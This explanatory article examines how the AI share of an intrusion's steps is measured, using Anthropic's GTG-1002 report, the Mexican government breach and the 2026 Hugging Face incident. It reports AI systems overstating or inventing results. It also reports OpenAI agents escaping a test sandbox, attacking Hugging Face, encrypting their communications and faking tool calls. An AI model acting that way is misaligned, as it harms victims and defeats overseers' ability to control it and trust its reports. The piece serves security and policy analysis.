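# Measuring the fraction of an intrusion's operational steps performed by AI

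## What the fraction is and why people want it

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system, together with what the intruder does once inside. Since 2025 some intruders have handed much of this work to AI models, and the companies that investigate them have begun to report the share of the work that the AI did. In the best-known example, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) put that share at 80 to 90 percent for a spying campaign against roughly thirty organisations. A figure of this kind is a step fraction, the number of steps credited to AI divided by the number of steps counted. Two careful people with the same evidence can get very different fractions, because they may disagree about what counts as a step and which steps to credit to AI.

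### How an intrusion unfolds

The operator, meaning the person or group that runs the intrusion, begins by picking a target. The next step is reconnaissance, which means finding out which of the target's machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run and who looks after them. The operator then uses a weakness, such as a flaw in a web server or an employee who will type a password into a fake page, to get into a first machine. That machine rarely holds what the operator is after, so they look around, collect passwords, try to gain higher permissions and move from machine to machine until they find something valuable, such as a customer database. The last stage is usually copying data out, though some operators encrypt or destroy it instead. Many also leave themselves a way back in.

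A person can do all of this by hand or with advice from a chatbot. An agent is an AI model that issues the commands itself, reads the results and chooses what to do next. The model only produces text, so it needs scaffolding, which is ordinary software that runs the commands, returns the output, stores notes and assigns tasks in sequence. In the campaign that Anthropic investigated, the scaffolding tracked each attack's progress and moved it from phase to phase, while several instances of the model Claude did separate jobs such as scanning networks and testing passwords. An agent's transcript is the record of its prompts, commands and results. An action is the smallest event in the transcript, usually one command.

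Much of the security field describes what intruders do using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE started in 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes a tactic, the attacker's reason for acting (gaining credentials, say), from a technique, a way of achieving it (copying stored passwords out of the operating system). The version released in October 2026 has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 finer sub-techniques for company networks and cloud systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The tactics have no fixed order, and a single intrusion may skip some of them. MITRE has sorted the campaign that Anthropic described into techniques, but its table of them has no column for who performed each one. That information appears only in the free text, if at all.

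### The formula

Let A be the number of steps credited to AI and H the number credited to humans. The step fraction is

F = A / (A + H)

If an intrusion had 40 steps and the agent performed 34 of them, F is 34/40, or 85 percent. This version needs every step to belong wholly to one side, and it counts them all alike. A weighted version drops both requirements:

F = Σ w(i)a(i) / Σ w(i)

Here i indexes the steps, a(i) is the AI's credit for step i, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it), and w(i) is the step's weight. If every weight is 1 and every credit is either 0 or 1, this reduces to the simple formula. A step can be weighted more heavily the harder it is to perform (a difficulty weight) or the more the outcome depends on it (a criticality weight).

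An analyst using either formula has to decide what to put into it. The first decision is the unit, since a step may be a single command or a whole phase of the attack. The analyst also has to decide how to assign credit when an agent proposes a move and a human approves it, or when a plain scanning program that is neither human nor AI does the work. Steps that left no trace in the available logs are missing from both the numerator and the denominator. Anthropic, for instance, could see only what the operators did with Claude. Finally, the analyst has to choose how to weight the steps. Leaving out weights is also a choice, because it counts picking the target and listing a folder equally.

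A toy intrusion with ten steps shows how much these choices matter. The weights are invented, and so is everything else in it.

| Step | Who does it | AI's credit | Difficulty weight | Criticality weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the target organisation | Operator | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 2. List its machines that face the internet | Agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Find a weakness in one of them | Agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
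| 4. Write a program that exploits the weakness | Agent | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 5. Approve the break-in | Operator | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 6. Run the program and get in | Agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7. Collect passwords from the machine | Agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8. Use them to enter other machines | Agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9. Search the databases and sort what is there | Agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10. Settle what to take, and copy it out | Both | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

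With equal weights, the credits add up to 7.5 out of 10, so F is 75 percent. If the operator chose the target in a meeting and the investigator has only the agent's transcript, step 1 drops out of the count and F rises to 7.5 out of 9, or 83 percent. F also changes with the unit counted. If the agent issued 497 commands over the whole intrusion and the operator typed three short messages (a name, an approval and a list of files to take), counting actions gives 497 out of 500, or 99.4 percent. Grouping the table into five phases (choosing, preparing, entering, spreading and taking), with half credit for any phase that both the agent and the operator took part in, gives 3 out of 5, or 60 percent.

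Weighting the steps can raise or lower F. Under the difficulty weights, the hard programming job in step 4 counts most, and F is 16.5/19, or 87 percent. Under the criticality weights, the operator's decisions count most, and F falls to 9.5/22, or 43 percent. The figures for this one intrusion range from 43 to 99.4 percent, depending on how F is calculated. Each is a correct answer to some question, but readers can't tell which question from a headline like "AI did X percent of the hack."

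### Who uses the figure

Step fractions appear mostly in threat reports, in which AI companies and security firms describe attacks they have investigated. They help readers distinguish a hacker who asks a chatbot for help from one who starts an agent and checks on it a few times. The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* covers a July 2026 report by the security firm Check Point and includes two such figures. One is Anthropic's, which the article gives as "up to 90 per cent" of an attack campaign. The other concerns a break-in at nine Mexican government agencies, where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, generated and executed about three-quarters of the commands that controlled the compromised computers. The attacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse stolen data and suggest the next targets. A count of commands on compromised machines leaves out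 that analysis, though it was also done by AI and may have shaped the whole attack.

People also want the number in order to compare incidents over time. Anthropic contrasted the campaign it detected in September 2025 with an operation it had reported a few months earlier, in which humans still directed the work closely. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described a later case as a shift from AI-assisted to AI-led hacking. A series of step fractions could show whether there is such a trend if the fractions shared a unit, but so far they don't. Anthropic's 80 to 90 percent is a share of "tactical work" in the September 2025 campaign, while the three-quarters figure from the Mexican case is a share of commands in an attack that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Plotting both on one chart would suggest that AI's role shrank over the winter, but the figures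 can't support that conclusion because they measure different things.

The fraction matters most for policy. If AI makes hacking more dangerous by removing the need for skilled people, the degree of autonomy seems a natural trigger for restrictions, such as requiring developers to pause or add safeguards once AI can run an intrusion by itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a similar trigger. One way a model can reach the "High" level in cybersecurity is by being able to automate end-to-end operations against reasonably hardened targets. One way to reach the "Critical" level is by being able to find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems "without human intervention". At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

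Neither definition includes a percentage. The phrase "without human intervention" describes what a model can do, which OpenAI judges through tests and expert assessment before any attack, although it resembles a requirement that F equal 1. Even without a percentage, the threshold has led OpenAI to restrict its work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model Astra, and the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training and a hold on the company's largest planned run, citing both Astra and a real security incident. By 1 September, OpenAI had rated Astra its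 first Critical model and was planning a release with limited access to the model's hacking abilities, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold*.

Other developers' policies mostly avoid numbers as well. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes xAI and Magic as unusual for their heavy use of quantitative benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure performance on test tasks, not the share of a real intrusion's steps performed by AI. Defense One's *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* reports that the Trump administration gave federal agencies until 1 August 2026 to develop a process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities and deciding which models need extra scrutiny. That process is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contains a numerical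 cut-off. None of these accounts mentions a law or treaty proposal that uses a step fraction, which is weak evidence that none exists. People cite the percentage in arguments about restrictions, but no known rule depends on it.

Autonomy may also be the wrong trigger. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High level requires "automating", when AI might enormously strengthen human hackers well before it automates their work. The step fraction can miss this help entirely. If steps are commands, a mediocre hacker who types every command on the advice of an excellent model scores F = 0, however much the advice achieved.

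### A number on its way into policy

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment written for governments with advisers nominated by more than thirty countries and international organisations, shows how such a figure reaches policymakers. Its February 2026 edition says that an attacker used a developer's models to automate "80–90% of the effort involved in an intrusion", leaving humans only the critical decision points (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The source was Anthropic, whose main statement was about tactical work across a campaign of many simultaneous intrusions. Anthropic also estimated the human share of "effort" at 10 to 20 percent, so the paraphrase is fair. But "effort" suggests labour or difficulty, while "tactical work" excludes strategic decisions such as whom to attack. A policymaker who reads only the report's sentence cannot tell that the denominator excluded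 some of what the humans did.

Bengio and colleagues also stated that no one had reported a fully autonomous, end-to-end AI attack in the real world. About five months later, on 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an intrusion into the AI-hosting company's systems had been "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later identified the intruder as OpenAI's own models, which had got past their isolation controls during a cybersecurity test.

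### Capability and harm are separate quantities

A high step fraction may reflect an easy target rather than a very capable AI, since a weak agent can perform every step of an attack on an undefended system. Conversely, a cautious operator who insists on approving every stage lowers F without making the model less capable. OpenAI's thresholds partly address this by specifying how well defended the target must be, but the step fraction does not account for the target's defenses. It does not account for success either, since in a count of actions, a failed login by the agent adds as much to A as a successful one. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results during the campaign and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have credentials that did not work.

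The fraction is an even weaker guide to harm. Hugging Face described an attack that AI drove from end to end. When the company disclosed it, it had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but had not finished checking whether customer data was affected. The spying campaign, with an AI share of 80 to 90 percent, produced a handful of confirmed intrusions among roughly thirty targets. The Mexican attack has the lowest reported share of the three, at three-quarters, yet according to The Straits Times, a single attacker breached 400 million tax, civil, vehicle, patient and electoral records. Record counts are a crude measure of damage, since a few documents from the right ministry could matter more than a whole vehicle register.

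## How two published percentages were produced

Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent and the figure of three-quarters for the Mexican break-ins come from very different evidence. Anthropic could watch the spying campaign through its own service because the attackers used Claude. Gambit Security, the Israeli start-up that investigated the Mexican case, worked from files that the attacker had left exposed. Each case has enough published detail to try some counting.

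### Where the 80 to 90 percent came from

Anthropic calls the group behind the spying campaign GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. In the full report, the company describes how it arrived at its percentage in one sentence, stating that "analysis of operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns" confirmed the figure. The report contains no count of steps or total number of requests, and Anthropic does not explain how it turned these three kinds of evidence into a percentage.

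The evidence establishes that the AI worked unattended for long stretches. At the peak, the attackers' software sent Claude thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than anyone can type or read. Anthropic also pointed to the disparity between the amount of data going into Claude and the amount of text coming out, which fits a model sorting through stolen files better than a chatbot explaining things to a person. But neither observation shows whether the AI performed 70 percent of the steps or 95 percent. The speed of the requests depends on how the agent ran, but the AI's share also depends on how much the humans did, and they may have done some of that work outside Claude.

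The public summary of the report originally gave the speed as thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" but did not change the percentage. The error is probably less serious than it looks, because the full report has the lower rate and the mistake may have been made only in writing the summary.

Anthropic's wording also varies. Besides "tactical work" and "total effort", Anthropic gave 80 to 90 percent as the AI's share of "tactical operations" in the full report's executive summary and of "the campaign" in the public summary. These can all be true only if the campaign involved very little strategic work. Suppose that humans did all the strategic work, such as choosing targets and approving break-ins, and that the AI did at most 90 percent of the tactical work. For the AI to have done at least 80 percent of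 all the work, tactical work must make up at least 0.8/0.9, or about 89 percent, of the total, which leaves at most about 11 percent for strategic work. That's believable if effort means hours of activity, but much less so if it means skill or judgement.

Later writers widened the claim further. *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, published by heise online, presents the figure as a share of "intrusion activities". *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, presents it as a share of "the work" against about thirty targets, with humans involved at only four to six decision points. Anthropic's phrase was "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", and the full report often uses "campaign" to mean the work against a single target. On that reading, attacks on thirty targets would have involved 120 to 180 decision points if all had run their full course, but only a handful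 succeeded.

The decision points also allow a rough check on what Anthropic could have been counting. Rearranging the formula for F gives the number of AI steps that goes with a given number of human steps:

A = H × F / (1 − F)

If the decision points were the only human steps, the AI performed between 16 and 54 steps per campaign. The low figure comes from four human steps and an AI share of 80 percent, and the high figure from six human steps and a share of 90 percent. Each AI step would then be a job like "scan the network" or "write the exploit". The steps can't be single requests, because a thousand requests and six human decisions would put the AI's share at 99.4 percent.

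Perhaps Anthropic's analysts thought in jobs of that size, or perhaps the humans did much more than make four to six decisions. It seems most likely that the range is an informed impression rather than a count. People who work with these models do give estimates like this. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) mentions a researcher who found a 13-year-old flaw in server software and credited Claude with roughly 80 percent of the work and his own refinement with the rest.

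### Recounting from Anthropic's examples

The closest thing to data in the full report is two example tables, which list Claude's actions in one column, the human operator's in the other, and the time each side took. One covers finding and exploiting a weakness. Claude's column has 14 actions under five headings (discovery, vulnerability analysis, exploit development, exploit delivery and post-exploitation), while the operator's has two entries, reviewing the AI's findings and approving the exploitation. The other table covers the theft of a database. Claude has nine actions, from logging in with stolen credentials to writing a summary, and the operator again reviews and approves.

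| What is counted | AI | Human | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation: listed actions | 14 | 2 | 87.5% |
| Exploitation: Claude's task headings, operator's listed actions | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| Exploitation: time | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 86–99% |
| Database theft: listed actions | 9 | 2 | 82% |
| Database theft: time | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 86–99% |
| Both examples: approval decisions | 0 | 2 | 0% |

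Each end of a time range pairs the shortest time for one party with the longest time for the other. In the exploitation example, if Claude works for one hour and the operator for ten minutes, Claude's share is 60/70, or 86 percent. If Claude works for four hours and the operator for two minutes, it is 240/242, or 99 percent.

Counting the listed actions puts both examples inside the published range, and pooling them gives 23 out of 27, or 85 percent, the middle of that range. Nothing in the report supports the conclusion that Anthropic got its figure this way, and the counts depend too much on how actions are grouped to settle the question. The 71 percent, for instance, comes from condensing Claude's 14 actions into five tasks while leaving the operator's two entries alone. If "reviews" and "approves" are also combined into a single task, the share goes back up to 5/6, or 83 percent.

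The examples also leave out human steps that came before the first scan. The operators had picked the target and persuaded Claude to take part by posing as employees of a legitimate security firm. With those two steps added, the exploitation example comes to 14/18, or 78 percent, just below the published range. Counting the operators' work building the attack software as another step gives 14/19, or 74 percent, but this understates the AI's share of a single intrusion, because the operators built the software once and used it against many targets.

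Measuring by time gives AI a higher share than Anthropic's estimate. In the two examples, the operator accounts for at most 14 percent of the time, whereas Anthropic estimated the human share of effort at 10 to 20 percent. So if the company was thinking of time, it must have included human work from outside these examples. Hours are also an odd measure of effort, because an hour of automated scanning is hardly equivalent to an hour of an experienced spy's attention.

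The zero in the last row is as correct as the other figures. It is the AI's share of three kinds of decision that Anthropic said humans made: moving from reconnaissance to active exploitation, using stolen credentials to go further into a network, and choosing what data to take and keep. Whether a person who approves a step should also get some credit for the step itself is a separate question.

All these counts include Claude's actions whether or not the results were valid, but the operators could not rely on those results without checking them. Claude reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries, and Anthropic wrote that the operation needed "careful validation of all claimed results". Checking is also work, and the only step in the database example that could include it is the operator's review, which together with the approval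 took 5 to 20 minutes for 2 to 6 hours of Claude's output. Either the operators checked hastily or they did much of the checking where Anthropic couldn't see it.

If two of Claude's nine database actions produced nothing real, and the operator needed one extra step each time to find this out, there would be seven useful AI steps and four human ones. The AI share would then be 64 percent instead of 82. Anthropic did not publish how often Claude invented or overstated its results, so the actual correction is unknown.

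### What the critics asked for

Several security researchers doubted the report. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, according to heise online. These are traces an attacker leaves, such as network addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, and other defenders use them to check whether the same attacker has broken into their systems. Daniel Card dismissed the report as "marketing guff" in a post that Digitpatrox quotes, though he acknowledged that AI is "a super boost".

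The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* also reports Card's argument that most organisations can't get people to choose decent passwords or patch the servers they know about, and that attackers already wreck these organisations with simple scripts. It quotes a Huntress Labs researcher known as "Russian Panda" on attackers automating "the boring stuff". It also contrasts Anthropic's report with one that the security firm Volexity had published that October, which did include indicators. Volexity's report covered attackers with suspected links to China who used AI.

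Card's complaint about weak defences is the most relevant to the percentage, since a high share may reflect easy targets. Anthropic's own description gives this some support. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source scanners, password crackers and similar tools, and wrote custom code mainly to connect these tools to Claude.

Beaumont's complaint is fair, but indicators of compromise would not have shown whether the percentage was right. A network address can help confirm that an attack happened and perhaps who was behind it, but not whether a person or a model chose a particular command. To check the 80 to 90 percent figure, outsiders would need a redacted transcript, or at least a table of how many actions the AI took in each phase and how many messages the operators sent.

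Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical information, according to Digitpatrox. The closest thing to a reply is in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, where Anthropic and outside AI security experts said that effective AI-driven attacks still require skilled humans. They acknowledged the importance of the human part, but their comments don't help estimate its size.

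### Three-quarters of the remote commands

The Mexican case has the counts that GTG-1002 lacks. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that Gambit published a blog post about the case on 24 February 2026 and a technical report on 10 April. Gambit's researchers found that 1,088 prompts (the attacker's written requests to the AI) led to 5,317 commands, which AI executed across 34 working sessions.

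Sessions averaged 32 prompts and 156 commands, or 4.9 commands per prompt. This suggests that a person entered a new request after about every five commands, though some unattended runs could have been much longer. The GTG-1002 operators apparently intervened much less often.

The 75 percent is a separate figure, and how it was calculated is less clear. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a summary of Gambit's technical report, attributes about 75 percent of "remote command execution" (running commands on somebody else's computer) to Claude Code. SOCRadar gives the numbers of prompts and commands in the same sentence, but doesn't explain whether the percentage comes from them.

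Other accounts interpret the phrase differently. According to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*, Claude Code ran around 75 percent of the remote commands sent to government computers. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* credits "AI-assisted workflows", which could include commands that a person typed on a model's advice. According to Xcitium's *Claude AI and Critical Infrastructure*, 75 percent of Claude Code's output consisted of remote command execution. This measures the makeup of Claude's output rather than its share of the intrusion's steps, so it could be true even if humans had run ten times as many commands as Claude did.

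None of these accounts confirms Hackread's reading that the 5,317 commands are the numerator. If it is right, there were about 7,089 remote commands in total (5,317/0.75), and Claude did not run 1,772 of them. This count leaves out the prompts, although writing a prompt is a human action, like typing a command. Including them would lower the AI's share to 65 percent.

The attacker also sent data from 305 servers at the federal tax authority through OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which produced 2,597 reports on it. Counting each report as one AI step raises the AI share further.

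| What is counted | AI | Everything else | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote commands* | 5,317 | 1,772 | 75% |
| Remote commands and prompts* | 5,317 | 2,860 | 65% |
| Claude's commands and the attacker's prompts only | 5,317 | 1,088 | 83% |
| Remote commands and GPT-4.1's reports* | 7,914 | 1,772 | 82% |
| Remote commands, reports and prompts* | 7,914 | 2,860 | 73% |

\* Assumes that the 5,317 commands are the numerator of the 75 percent.

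The figure in the third row does not depend on any assumption about the 75 percent, and it happens to fall within Anthropic's range for GTG-1002. A reader who saw only that figure could conclude that the two operations were about equally autonomous, even though one attacker was giving new instructions every few commands.

The other rows assume that all 5,317 AI-executed commands were remote, which may not be true. The published figure is for "AI-executed commands", not specifically remote ones, and a coding agent also runs commands on its user's own machine, for example to edit a file. If only 4,000 of the 5,317 were remote, the total would be 5,333 remote commands, and adding the prompts would give 62 percent instead of 65, so an error of this kind would make little difference to the result.

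The choice to count remote commands matters more. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial-security firm Dragos, covers the part of the case involving a water utility in the Monterrey area. At Gambit's request, Dragos analysed more than 350 recovered files, most of them AI-generated attack scripts. One was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, written entirely by Claude. A count of remote commands leaves out the work of writing this program, and running it might add only one command to the total. Dragos called Claude the "primary technical executor" of the intrusion and gave no percentage.

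Some of the human work is also missing. According to SOCRadar, the attacker began preparing in November 2025, and had set up a project, written prompts and approved command patterns before attacking live systems. Check Point Research reports that the attacker also saved standing instructions, which Claude Code loaded at the start of every later session. A count of prompts would include these instructions as one human action at most, though they influenced thousands of commands.

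The totals also include failures. SOCRadar reproduces a log in which Claude revised an attack script eight times in seven minutes, which could add eight AI steps to the count. Gambit's Eyal Sela says in the technical report that Claude also refused or resisted some requests throughout the campaign. Each refused prompt adds to the human count but not the AI count, so refusals lower F even if the attacker eventually succeeds.

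### What each investigator could see

A model provider such as Anthropic has a good record of what its own model did, but it sees the humans only when they write to the model. Evidence in the GTG-1002 case suggested that the spies later handed their access to other teams for longer-term operations. The 80 to 90 percent figure leaves out any work those teams did by hand.

A provider can also miss AI work done with another company's model. According to press coverage quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims in the Mexican case and banned the accounts involved. Its records would have included the Claude sessions but not the 2,597 reports from GPT-4.1. OpenAI's records would have lacked the Claude sessions, so either company working alone would have got the overall AI share wrong.

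Gambit could see more of the attacker's activity. According to Expert Insights, it found the attacker's conversation logs with Claude accessible online, and the material recovered from the attacker's servers covered both models. That evidence would still lack anything the attacker deleted or did on a machine that the investigators never found. Check Point Research and Hackread describe one attacker, while Live Science describes a small group. If there was a second person, some of their work may be missing from the 34 sessions.

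By contrast, an investigator who starts from the victim's computers has plenty of commands but little idea whether a person or an AI chose them. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined an April 2026 intrusion at a Mexican transport organisation. On the compromised machine, the team found numbered scripts showing repeated failures and fixes, which it judged consistent with the use of a language model. In a separate Brazilian campaign, the attackers tried nine versions of one tool within two hours, and their server held files with names such as "exploit_careful.py".

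Those are reasonable clues, but a persistent human might also number scripts and try again. In the transport case, firmer evidence came from the attackers' server, which hosted a chat interface for language models. Unit 42 published network addresses and file fingerprints from the two campaigns, the kind of evidence Beaumont had wanted from Anthropic. It did not estimate the AI's share of either campaign.

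Publicly known cases are also an unusual sample. In May 2026, Check Point Research noted that all the operations in its digest had been discovered through the attackers' carelessness or monitoring by AI companies, and none through victims' defences. A careful operator who runs a model on private hardware would avoid both kinds of detection, so published step fractions may mostly describe careless operators and users of commercial models.

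The Hugging Face intrusion two months later shows how a victim's logs and an AI provider's transcripts can complement each other. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack, which *BlueSTAR* describes as thousands of individual actions, but it took OpenAI to identify the intruder as its own models. Matching the two records command by command would give a far better count than either alone.

### Putting bounds on an incomplete record

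When a log contains steps that nobody can attribute, an honest count gives a range. Let A be the steps known to be the AI's, H the steps known to be human, and U the steps whose author is unknown. If the AI really performed x of the unknown steps, then

F = (A + x) / (A + H + U)

Since x can't be less than 0 or more than U, F must lie between two bounds:

A / (A + H + U) ≤ F ≤ (A + U) / (A + H + U)

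The gap between the bounds is U/(A + H + U), the share of steps that nobody can attribute. If that share is a fifth, the range is 20 percentage points wide, however carefully the investigator sorts the other steps.

In a hypothetical intrusion with 100 recorded steps, the agent's transcript accounts for 60, the operator typed 15, and the other 25 are commands on the victim's computers that match neither record. F, the AI's share of the steps, is between 60 and 85 percent. An investigator who leaves out the 25 unknown steps would report 60/75, or 80 percent. This assumes that the AI also performed 80 percent of the unknown steps, a guess that is often poor. If the transcript is complete and the operator used no other model, the AI performed none of the 25, and F is 60 percent.

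Timing can narrow the range, but it needs care. Suppose that ten of the 25 unknown commands arrived within two seconds, too fast for a person to have typed them one by one. Counting them as AI steps would raise the lower bound to 70 percent, but an ordinary script could have issued them just as quickly, so their speed is only weak evidence that an AI model did.

In the Mexican case, the 1,772 remaining commands in the assumed total could reasonably be counted as U, the unknown steps. Claude did not run them, but a script or another model could have, so they were not necessarily run by a person. With 5,317 AI steps, 1,088 human prompts and 1,772 unknown steps, F lies between 65 and 87 percent. This range still depends on the assumption about the numerator, and it covers only commands and prompts.

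GTG-1002 is harder because U is unknown, since Anthropic can't count what it never saw. Anyone can still calculate how many unseen human steps would change the conclusion. In the exploitation example, with 14 listed AI actions and two human ones, two more human steps would lower the share below 80 percent, and 12 more would lower it to half. Omissions of that size would hardly change the Mexican figure. With the prompts included, it would take about 130 unseen human steps to lower the share from 65 to 64 percent, so leaving out the choice of all nine agencies would make almost no difference.

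## What counts as one step

Missing a few human steps changes the measured AI share far more in Anthropic's exploitation example than in the Mexican case. Anthropic's example has only 16 steps, each a sizeable task, while the Mexican case counts each of thousands of commands as a step. The choice of unit therefore determines much of the result.

### From a single command to a whole phase

An action is the finest unit investigators normally use, although they could also count every message a command sends over the network. The table lists the main alternatives, roughly from fine to coarse.

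| Unit | Example | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | One command | Order, timing and failures | Any sense of what the command was for |
| Cluster | A run of commands that try one way in | Most of the order, with less clutter | The number of attempts inside each cluster |
| Sub-goal | Getting administrator rights on one machine | The purpose of the work | How much work it took |
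| Technique | Forging login tokens | A common vocabulary for comparing intrusions | Repetition and order |
| Phase | Reconnaissance | The outline of the whole intrusion | Who did what within the phase |

Techniques don't fit neatly into this order, because one technique can serve many sub-goals and a sub-goal can take several techniques. A count of distinct techniques also doesn't show how often each one occurred. Anthropic found 482 distinct sub-techniques across 832 accounts, and a sub-technique that one account used once added as much to that total as one that hundreds of accounts used.

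A program can count actions, but counting sub-goals takes someone who understands the intrusion, and two analysts may divide the same intrusion differently. Sub-goals are still probably the fairest unit for comparing people with AI. If a person and an agent each get administrator rights on a machine, each completes one step, even if the person needed three commands and the agent needed ninety.

### Splitting and merging steps

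Suppose that the AI performed A steps and humans performed H, with at least one of each. If an analyst splits every AI step into k parts and leaves the human steps alone, the step fraction becomes

F(k) = kA / (kA + H)

If each of the A AI steps is split into k smaller steps and the H human steps are left whole, the human share is H/(kA + H). As k grows, this share approaches zero and F, the AI share, approaches 1. With six AI steps and four human ones, F starts at 60 percent. Splitting each AI step into ten raises F to 60/64, or 94 percent, even though the intrusion is the same, and splitting each into 66 raises it to 396/400, or 99 percent.

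Merging has the opposite effect. If the analyst combines the AI's steps in groups of m, F becomes

(A/m) / (A/m + H) = A / (A + mH)

In the same example, merging the AI's six steps into three gives 3/7, or 43 percent, and merging them into one gives 1/5, or 20 percent. Merging can't bring F to zero, because at least one AI step remains, but splitting the human steps without limit pushes F toward zero.

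If the analyst splits each of the A AI steps into k parts and each of the H human steps into j parts, F becomes kA/(kA + jH). This depends only on the ratio of k to j, so a finer unit doesn't change F if it splits both kinds of step equally. Real records rarely split them equally, because a transcript contains every command an agent issues, while ten minutes of an operator's thinking may appear as one short message.

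The record of the intrusion into Hugging Face shows how a single file can be split into many entries. OpenAI's agents passed notes to each other on an improvised message board, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The board held about 1.2 million entries but only a little over 70,000 messages and files, because the agents had to break each file into hundreds or thousands of entries. If people had posted another 30,000 messages of one entry each, the AI's share of the communication would have been 70 percent by message and 98 percent by entry.

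### How Hugging Face rebuilt the record

OpenAI's agents escaped from ExploitGym, a test in which an AI has to find and exploit flaws in software. They then took over a third party's sandbox (a computer set up to run untrusted code) and attacked Hugging Face from it. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox. According to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier's (2026) *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, its investigators matched those logs to shell commands, submissions to the sandbox and the company's own platform logs. They recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July 2026 and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters.

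The agents had split up and encrypted much of what they sent. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after working out the encryption key. An encrypted message can still count as one action, but nobody can tell which sub-goal or technique it served until someone decodes it. Counts of actions are therefore more reliable than counts of coarser units when the record is poor.

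A cluster contains 2.8 actions on average. Hugging Face's summary gives no rule for where one cluster ends and the next begins, and the average does not show how much cluster sizes vary. One cluster of more than 11,000 actions and 6,279 clusters of one action each would give the same average. The company used AI to rebuild the timeline because 17,600 actions were too many to sort by hand. Wijk and colleagues also relied on AI to analyse their data, and they did not catch some of its errors for some time, including one in which it missed a large amount of data. Grouping by AI needs to be checked against a sample grouped by people.

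The total is also incomplete. One sentence in Hugging Face's first disclosure mentions both "tens of thousands of automated actions" and a log of "more than 17,000 recorded events". Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack, or only about 25 recovered actions per agent. Most of the transcripts they reviewed were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so the agents almost certainly did far more than Hugging Face could recover.

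In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, the agents had also faked some tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. All the fakes that the investigators found were small tests. Each fake call would still count as one action, but an analyst sorting actions by technique could put it in the wrong category.

### One intrusion in several units

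No human directed the individual steps, according to Hugging Face's timeline, excerpted at length in skybrian's Tildes forum post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. H is therefore zero and F is 100 percent, whether the analyst counts 17,600 actions, 6,280 clusters or the two stages Hugging Face divided the campaign into.

This holds only if the count starts after people have set up the test. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that people still chose the goal, the evaluation design, the tools, the computing power and the permissions. Adding those five choices to the count of actions lowers the AI's share to 99.97 percent. In a count of phases, the choices would form one human phase, and if the AI's work made up five more, the AI's share would be 83 percent.

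The unit has a much larger effect on how big each part of the intrusion appears. For each day, noze gives the number of actions and describes the main activity.

| Day in July | Main activity | Actions | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a channel for commands | 3,779 | 21% |
| 10 | Reconnaissance | 1,135 | 6% |
| 11 | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers and network | 7,677 | 44% |
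| 12 | Exploring the internal network and source code | 3,892 | 22% |
| 13 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up | 1,130 | 6% |

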